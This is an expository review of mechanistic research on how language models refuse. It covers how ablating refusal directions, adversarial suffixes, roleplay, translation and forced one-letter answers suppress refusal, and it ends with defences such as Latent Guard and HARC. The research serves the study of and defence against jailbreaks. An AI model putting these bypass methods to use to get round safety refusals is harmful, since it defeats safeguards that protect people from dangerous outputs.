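The edit barely changed performance on general tests. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse.

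### Support for three premises

The ablation adds no information about poisons or malware, and the direction itself comes from requests alone, with no examples of harmful answers. If an edited model gives a competent harmful answer, the capability must therefore already have been in its weights, as premise 1 requires. The opposite effects of ablation and steering support premise 2, that refusal depends on a signal in the activations. The steady test scores support premise 3, that the signal can change while the rest of the processing still works. This support is less direct, because the tests used harmless questions and the classifiers judged whether answers were harmful, not whether they were correct.

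None of this bears on premise 4, because a user can choose only the tokens and cannot edit the activations.

### How one suffix lowered the signal

Arditi and colleagues' evidence about inputs comes from one experiment, in which a single suffix lowered the signal along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B to about the level of harmless requests. To find out how the suffix did this, they examined the model's attention heads. Each attention step has several heads, which select earlier tokens and bring in information from them. They measured how far each head's output extended along the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests.

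When the adversarial suffix followed the request, these heads' attention at the last token moved from the request to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect.

So the eight heads that would have raised the signal had largely stopped attending to the harmful words. Other heads could still attend to the request, as could any head at later tokens once the answer had begun. That may be how the model was able to answer it, but the experiment did not test this.

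The researchers also leave open what the direction represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger" and cause refusal only indirectly, a possibility that later studies of harm recognition examine.

### Thousands of suffixes on newer models

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried each suffix on the requests for which the search had not optimised it. For request $i$ and suffix $j$ they defined the push away from refusal as

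$$\Delta_{ij}=\langle a_i,r\rangle-\langle a_{ij},r\rangle,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for the plain request, $a_{ij}$ the activation with the suffix attached, and the brackets denote how far an activation extends along $r$, multiplied by the length of $r$.

In all four models, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced alignment with the refusal direction, and the three least successful hardly changed it. Across 990,000 pairs per model, a larger push away from that direction went with a higher chance of success. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 35 in Llama-2-7B. These results answer the main doubt about the original experiment, that its one suffix might have been unusual.

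The link between the push and a suffix's success is still a correlation. Suffixes also move activations at right angles to the refusal direction, and larger sideways movements were also associated with success. When Ball and colleagues put all their measures into one statistical model, the push still had a positive effect in all four models, while sideways movement had a positive effect in two and a negative effect in the other two. Searches that target the refusal direction can produce somewhat more successful suffixes, which suggests that the push is partly a cause.

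The attention result also held in a larger study. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised against a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking it from the template tokens just before the answer consistently made the jailbreaks fail, while blocking it from other groups did so only occasionally. They then took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same instruction and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. This made the failed attack succeed in most pairs.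 The suffix therefore works mostly through its effect on a few template tokens, which the model processes before it starts to answer.

At the last of those tokens, the suffix contributed over one and a half times as much to the attention output as other kinds of suffix did, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that dominated the attention output more also worked on more requests, and the researchers checked this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B as well. Weakening this dominance at least halved the attacks' success and left the model almost as useful. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to the whole attention output rather than to the refusal direction, so their work extends the finding about attention more than the finding about the signal.

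Adversarial suffixes do not work reliably on every model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the standard suffix search was ineffective on both models it studied, so the researchers had to use suffixes from an existing collection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to have several refusal directions. Optimised suffixes lowered its alignment with each of five directions by only 10–15%.

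Readable prompts can lower the signal too. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form and placed both inside roleplay scenarios. They measured how much of the usual difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests remained at the template tokens. In three models, 9–14% remained when the roleplay overturned a refusal and 26–30% when the model still refused. Adding the missing difference back restored refusal, and at some settings it did so in every case, but the researchers built and tested this edit on the same requests.

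The Llama and Qwen models had a system prompt for the plain requests but not for the roleplay prompts. Gemma-2-9B had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the difference in system prompts probably does not explain it.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, so it has many more points at which it can decide to refuse. The suffix studies above did not include reasoning models, and the main experiments on refusal directions in these models edit activations instead of prompts. Those experiments retest premises 1 to 3, but they do not test whether the suffix result holds for reasoning models.

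In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in four open reasoning models. They computed one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning. Ablating the direction from the reasoning reduced the refusal rate on 487 harmful and borderline prompts from 93.4% to 3.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety policies, and from 60.0% to 7.5% in Qwen3-8B.

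Those figures overstate the quality of the answers. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, the ablated GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B averaged only about 0.5 out of 1 on Souly and colleagues' rubric. Ablation also typically lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models. Some of the contrast with the earlier chat models may come from the tests, because a small disturbance at every token is more likely to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning than in a short multiple-choice answer.

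The written reasoning can itself sustain a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused and steered the model away from refusal. The steered model complied with 39% of the requests when they kept its original reasoning, 70% when it had no reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. Without steering, the model complied with 48% when they gave it the reasoning it had written under steering.

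Each token of reasoning goes back into the model as input, so a chain of thought that supports refusal could keep raising the signal that steering lowers. Yang and colleagues infer that this makes reasoning models more resistant to attacks that edit only activations. The inference holds only where the old reasoning stays fixed, which was a condition of the experiment. An attacker with access to activations would let the model write new reasoning, so the relevant figure for that attacker is 94%. The study covers one small model, which was trained mostly to imitate a larger one and has no documented safety training of its own.

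### One direction across fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and tested models from four families on 572 harmful prompts per language. Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in all the languages, even though a translated request has very different tokens. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked. In three models, ablating any of them brought compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language.

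The directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Translating the harmful prompts still changed how often the models refused, though it should have little effect if they share one refusal mechanism across languages. Before any ablation, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied much less often overall, but its rate still rose from 0.4% in English to 56.6% in Yoruba.

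Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In many languages, the activations for the two lie closer together, so a harmful request produces a weaker refusal signal. The refusal mechanism is present in Yoruba, but the prompt only partly activates it. This supports premise 4 with an ordinary change of wording that requires no search or access to the weights.

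It is less clear how useful the answers were, because the researchers translated the replies into English and had a classifier decide only whether each one refused or complied. A reply based on a misreading of the request, or one that only translates it, could count as compliance, as happened with Zulu and Scots Gaelic in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Forcing a one-letter answer

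The format of a question can suppress refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They put each question to both models in its original form and again as an open question without the options.

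The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even when they refused the open version most of the time. They also answered these questions correctly about as often as questions they never refused. The models therefore had the knowledge, and whether they used it depended on the format.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers measured how closely prompts aligned with the refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Open-ended questions that the model usually refused scored 0.11–0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, and plainly harmless prompts about 0.03. In Qwen3-8B the difference had the same sign but was small and noisy, and the model had refused few questions to begin with.

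To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues added the parts of the multiple-choice prompt one at a time. Given only the question and its options, Llama began its reply with a typical refusal word with a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to answer with a single letter cut that probability to about 0.05. Adding a sentence that introduced the item as a multiple-choice question had much less effect.

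Part of that fall is expected, because a model that follows an instruction to write only A, B, C or D will give a low probability to every other opening, including the first word of a refusal. The lower alignment with the refusal direction is better evidence that the format affects the refusal signal and not just the choice of first word. When the researchers disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Selecting a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, though only weakly by this measure. The same test on Qwen3-8B did not bring refusal back.

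Forcing a model to answer with a letter is a limited kind of jailbreak, because the options already contain the answer and the model only has to pick it. It matters more for interpreting test scores. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP can show that a model has dangerous knowledge even if the model would refuse to explain it, but a high score does not show whether the model would refuse an open question on the same subject.

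## Eleven kinds of refusal and the search for more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal directions from harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests for other reasons. A model may reply that it cannot see an attachment, that a question lacks necessary details, or that it is a program and has no childhood memories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of request and tests whether the directions are interchangeable. If they are not, an ordinary input may have to lower several signals instead of one, which matters for premise 4.

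### Eleven prompt sets and the angles between them

The eleven sets of prompts come from four public datasets. Six sets contain requests that raise safety or policy concerns, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests for things the model cannot do and questions that treat it as a person. Two contain incomplete requests and questions with no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal by mixing unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar.

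For each set, the researchers computed a difference of means from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They did this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They compared the Gemma directions by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(r,s)=\frac{r\cdot s}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert},$$

where $r\cdot s$ multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the sum is zero, which means that they are at right angles.

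The cosine similarity between two of the eleven directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, an angle of about 53 to 66 degrees. It was 0.92 for crime and hate speech, but only 0.13 for general safety and incomplete requests. Directions computed from fresh prompts of the same kind had similarities of at least 0.95 on average, so the differences between kinds are not sampling noise.

The directions might instead reflect the topics of the prompts. To check this, the researchers rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then steered Gemma with the new directions. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects and two had none.

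A similarity near 0.5 is hard to interpret because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. If the harmless prompts average (0, 0) and two kinds of refused prompt average (4, 0) and (2, 3.46), all three points are 4 apart and the two directions have a similarity of 0.5. The similarity is 0.5 whenever two kinds of prompt differ from each other as much as each differs from the harmless prompts, whether or not they share a refusal signal.

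*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison. It used 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format: an unsafe request, a question the model could not know the answer to, and an answerable counterpart to each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from their counterparts was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but one trained on the knowledge questions was only 58–63% accurate on unsafe requests. The two kinds of refusal seem to overlap substantially, but each also has a part of its own.

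### Steering and ablation point different ways

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Steering Gemma with any of the eleven directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on the prompts that called for refusal and to 93–100% on the harmless ones. Results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

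No direction made the models more selective about what they refused, but the choice of direction changed how they worded their refusals. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, every refusal in the sample cited the model's limits as a program. With the direction for inappropriate topics, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The styles were less distinct in the other two models.

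The refusal rates are similar partly because the push was so strong that the model refused nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ. At 60% of that strength, the crime direction still made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47% of them.

Ablation seemed to reduce safety refusals more than other kinds. The researchers removed a single safety direction from Gemma and retested it on prompts it had originally refused. The refusal rate fell to 15% or less on every safety-related set, but only to 34–45% on the four sets about abilities and unclear requests. Llama and Qwen still refused 11–49% of the prompts in those four sets. However, the researchers had chosen prompts that Gemma refused, so the other two models may not have refused all of them before ablation.

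Joad and colleagues infer that these other refusals rely on further components. But in the same figures, removing a safety direction eliminated more than half of Gemma's refusals unrelated to safety, which suggests considerable overlap.

The effect of ablation also depends on which prompts produce the direction. On a mixed pool of refused requests, ten of Gemma's eleven directions each removed at most 4% of refusals. The best single direction removed 81% in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. The paper's summary table lists these three figures under a direction drawn evenly from all eleven sets, but its detailed results list them under other ways of choosing prompts. Evenly drawn directions averaged between 27% and 46%. In Gemma, two selections from the same dataset gave directions that removed 76% and 2% of refusals. So if one direction fails to remove a refusal, that is only weak evidence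 that the refusal has a separate component.

### Features that the refusals share

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $z_j$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero, so each activation uses only a few directions. Researchers call the dictionary's directions features, and interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it.

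For each prompt set, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features raised refusal and over-refusal together, much as before. Steering with random features had far weaker effects.

They then took the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for each set. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. Joad and colleagues describe a shared core of refusal features, with a tail of others specific to a subject or style. On this account, the eleven directions combine mostly the same features in different proportions.

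The steering result is stronger evidence for this than the overlap. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The shared pool of harmless prompts could also make the lists more alike. The labels are uncertain too, since a language model labelled one feature as detecting requests with missing input when given examples from all the sets, but malware requests when given examples from only the crime set.

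### Cones of refusal directions

Subtracting means gives one direction for each pair of prompt sets. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects. Their method starts with a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it so that ablating it stops refusal, steering with it causes refusal, and little else changes. Arditi and colleagues had looked for the same properties among their candidates. The resulting directions disabled refusal about as well as a difference of means and lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less.

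The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ in which no vector has a negative weight:

$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

The basis vectors are at right angles. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane, like the compass bearings from north to east. The weights cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

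Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and did so faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones.

A cone does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model adds two values and refuses when the total exceeds 3, and a harmful request scores 2 on each. Removing either value reduces the total to 2 and stops the refusal. The two directions are at right angles, and each of them controls refusal, as does every direction between them. But the model has only one refusal signal, the total. With five equal values, removing one would reduce the total by only a fifth, which would also explain why the weakest directions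 lose their effect in larger cones.

### Directions that do not affect each other

Ablating one direction can affect another at right angles to it. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference of means. When they ablated it in Gemma-2-2B, the activations also became less aligned with the difference of means in later layers. Ablating the difference of means likewise reduced alignment with the other direction. Subtracting one component leaves the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and those values can affect both.

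The researchers therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer considered:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big),\qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\big).$$

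They added a penalty for breaking this rule to their search and found several directions that approximately satisfied it. Each direction disabled refusal less often than the difference of means, but far more often than a random vector. The attack success rate in Gemma-2-2B rose steadily as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four it passed the rate for the difference of means.

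This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are, because the effects add up. But signals that do not affect each other could still feed the same final decision, and the search enforced independence only in the first 90% of layers. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

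### Secondary directions that feed a dominant one

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a more hierarchical arrangement. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further to refuse a range of jailbreaks and compared its activations before and after. At each layer, they fitted a linear map to the change and split the map into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and in the middle layers it responded mostly to words for harmful subjects.

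Smaller directions responded to how a jailbreak framed its request. One was active on words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and tended to reduce the dominant signal. Another was active on mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and tended to increase that signal.

The researchers then removed one secondary direction that responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a demand for a cheerful opening. The model lost its ability to refuse PAIR jailbreaks, which often have this form, but still refused other kinds. Removing the dominant direction ended refusal altogether.

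Suppressing most of the secondary directions together also lowered refusal, without directly altering the dominant direction. The dominant signal moved further from its level for harmless prompts, rather than towards it as it would if it had simply lost its inputs. The secondary directions clearly influence refusal, but a single number with a fixed threshold does not describe how they do so.

### Whether an attacker must defeat every component

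If each component can cause refusal by itself, the attacker has to suppress them all. If the components contribute to one total, the attacker can weaken whichever is easiest to reach.

Some results suggest that models have backup mechanisms for refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that removing several directions suppresses refusal more than removing one. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) finds that two methods of choosing neurons pick sets that overlap by only 3–6%, yet either set is enough to install refusal. In small Qwen models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds a refusal signal spread over several directions, and removing any single attention head did not eliminate refusal.

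However, removing one direction can disable refusal even when many attention heads contribute to it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that it took 67 attention heads to account for 80% of the heads' specific contribution to refusal in OLMo-3-7B. Ablating one direction cut the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero and barely changed its moral judgements. Removing refusal affected moral judgements more in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell from 75% to about 60%.

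Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) test most directly how many directions are necessary in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They steered and ablated one, two, three or five directions at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked nearly as well as more, and several different directions each worked about equally well on their own. When an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions did not give reliable control. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) concludes from this literature that an attacker may need to remove only one direction even when a model represents refusal in several dimensions.

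The ablation evidence therefore suggests that refusals of harmful requests share a control, at least in these small and medium-sized open models. The refusals that survived in Joad and colleagues' experiment offer little protection, since someone seeking dangerous information does not need the model to answer incomplete questions. The cones also suggest that attackers have more directions to target, because ablating any one of many can disable refusal. Developers who want backup refusal mechanisms may have to train for them deliberately.

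An attacker who can only write text might still have to lower several refusal signals, since a prompt cannot delete a direction from every layer. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to lower one of their independent directions, which jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. But they also optimised the suffixes to produce a compliant answer, so the suffixes may have lowered other refusal signals.

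Pan and colleagues tested the effect of text more directly by having a second model reword jailbreaks to avoid the cues that had contributed most to refusal. After safety training on 80 examples of each attack, including the rewording attack, the reworded prompts still succeeded 42% of the time, while the other four attacks succeeded 12% of the time or less. With 160 examples of each, the reworded prompts' success rate fell to 30%. The rewording also moved the dominant signal towards its level for harmless prompts, as expected under the shared-control account.

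## Models that recognise a harmful request and still answer it

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represents harm, which then leads to refusal, or represents refusal itself. If a single signal represented both, any input that lowered it would also keep the model from recognising the harm, and a detector that reads activations would miss it too. If the signals were separate, an input might lower refusal while the model still recognised the harm.

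Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. In the narrow sense used here, a model recognises harm if its activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests, and if changing those activations changes its answer when asked whether a request could cause harm.

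### Two places in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens were missing. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request, so they compared activations at the last template token, just before the answer, with activations at the last token of the user's message.

Harm and refusal usually occur together, so the researchers needed requests with only one of the two. They collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, all worded plainly and without jailbreaks. They then checked whether each activation was closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to the cluster of answered harmless ones.

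At the last token of the message, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even if the model went on to answer it. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so answered harmful requests lay near answered harmless ones. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The activations grouped by harm in all the models only at the last token of the message.

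Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the template tokens. The model may have changed its judgement of harm by that point, so that it refuses a harmless request because it now judges the request harmful. They used steering to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the last token of the message and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity of about 0.1). But steering with either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions do different things.

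Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which harm calls for a word of agreement. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their conference slides give two examples:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
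| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model answer "Certainly" for the cake, but it did not. This result is good evidence that the refusal and harm directions differ.

This result is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No". The direction seems to favour the word "No" whatever the request, which would hide any change in the model's judgement of the cake. A reader of the paper's online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect, which is to make words of refusal more likely, and that the context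 determines which words appear.

### Jailbreaks that leave recognition in place and jailbreaks that do not

Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals on jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal remained high for some jailbreaks. In those cases the model had recognised the harm, but this had not led it to refuse.

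Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the pattern depends on the attack. They took successful jailbreaks of three kinds and measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 27 of 32:

| Attack | Disguise | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | A persona for the model to adopt | High | Low |
| PAIR | A rewording by a second model | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | A programming task | Low | Low |

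DAN matches the case Zhao and colleagues describe. CodeAttack prompts were close to harmless ones on both measures, so the model apparently did not recognise the request as harmful.

PAIR is harder to explain, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was high at layer 27. A high signal there is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. Part of the reason may be that layer 27 comes after the computation that matters most, since the harmfulness and refusal directions in this model are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate only in the later layers.

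The pattern was also less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN and PAIR prompts scored moderately to highly on both signals at the layer that Chua and colleagues plotted, but PAIR's harm signal was below zero in the paper's layer-by-layer averages.

In a broader study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that successful jailbreaks usually weaken a model's recognition of harm. They tested seven chat models using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing each request with a harmless version that kept most of its wording. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced alignment with this direction at the end of the message.

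However, the size of the drop in the harm signal did not predict how often a jailbreak succeeded. Asking for the answer as a poem caused one of the largest drops, but it worked on only 30–63% of requests in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. In Qwen1.5-14B, a persona jailbreak lowered the signal much less but succeeded about 96% of the time.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured how far the harm signal fell, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether a request was still closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. If harmful requests average 5 on some measure of harm and harmless ones average 0, a jailbreak that lowers a request from 5 to 3 removes 40% of the signal but leaves the request closer to the harmful average.

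Part of the drop may also come from measuring it at the last token, which in a jailbreak prompt often belongs to the text disguising the request rather than to the request itself. When Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery averaged over all the tokens instead, the drops were smaller in every model but one.

They also tested whether weaker recognition causes jailbreaks to succeed. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the activations and called the result a jailbreak vector. Subtracting one type's vector from the activations usually stopped other types as well. They then removed the harmfulness component from each vector and tried again. The table shows the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked:

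| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

In Vicuna and Qwen, the vectors lost much of their effect when the harmfulness component was removed, so weaker recognition accounts for a large part of how these jailbreaks work. Even without that component, the vectors did better than a random vector, which suggests at least one other mechanism. In MPT, removing the component made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that a single harmfulness direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm, so some of the remaining effect could still come from weaker recognition.

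### What an attacker needs to keep intact

DAN provides evidence from inside the model for premise 3, that the refusal signal can change while the processing of the request stays intact. The model still recognises the request as harmful as the refusal signal falls, and to do that it must have worked out at least roughly what the request asks for.

The attacks that defeat recognition don't contradict premise 3, because a model can work out what a request asks for without classing it as harmful. The invented example can include a harm value between the content value and the refusal value. A plain harmful request might then produce (3, 3, 4). An attack like DAN would change this to (3, 3, 1), and one like CodeAttack to (3, 0, 0). The content value is 3 in both cases, so the model can still answer. None of these studies measured the content value, so how fully the attacks preserve it has to be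 judged from tests of the answers.

When the model recognises a harmful request but still answers it, as with an attack like DAN, a defender can read that signal of recognition or train the model to act on it. An attack like CodeAttack produces little recognition, so the model has to learn to recognise the disguised request, or something has to check the answer as the model writes it.

### Reading the harm signal directly

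Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the last token of the message is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster, regardless of whether the model is about to refuse. Its performance was comparable to or better than that of Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, across the types of jailbreak tested.

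Latent Guard's largest highlighted advantage over Llama Guard was on persuasion prompts, which present a harmful request as if it had a good purpose. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. This suggests that Qwen2 still internally represented roughly three quarters of these prompts as harmful, even though it answered them. It represented the other quarter as harmless, so a detector that relies on this internal signal alone could not have caught them.

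Latent Guard was also good at identifying harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so it could reduce over-refusal as well as catch attacks. It also withstood adversarial fine-tuning, because the harm signal was largely unchanged after further training had taught a model to accept harmful requests. That would help a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without the detector.

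### Training refusal to follow recognition

HARC, which is short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, changes the model instead of adding a detector. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activate both signals together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the last token of the message, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

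$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the margin $m$ set to 0.5. A request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies whenever either signal is above zero.

A matching penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch requests that the model recognises as harmful only after it starts to reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless ones close to the original model's.

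The penalty adds two separate terms, so nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on recognition. Training links the two indirectly, by raising both signals on the same requests. The penalty still had the intended effect. The two directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers, and the model's representations of DAN and PAIR prompts moved closer to those of plain harmful requests.

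Chua and colleagues tested PAIR, CodeAttack, a persuasion attack and DeepInception, but not DAN, the clearest case of a model recognising a harmful request and still answering it. A model judge graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. They call their results attack success rates, but the figures are average grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not the share of requests that succeeded. The table gives each figure before and after HARC. Its last two columns show the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused on XSTest and on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal.

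| Model | Harm score, four attacks | Harm score, CodeAttack | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9 → 3.5 | 7.4 → 8.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1 → 2.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8 → 6.5 | 2.0 → 7.4 |
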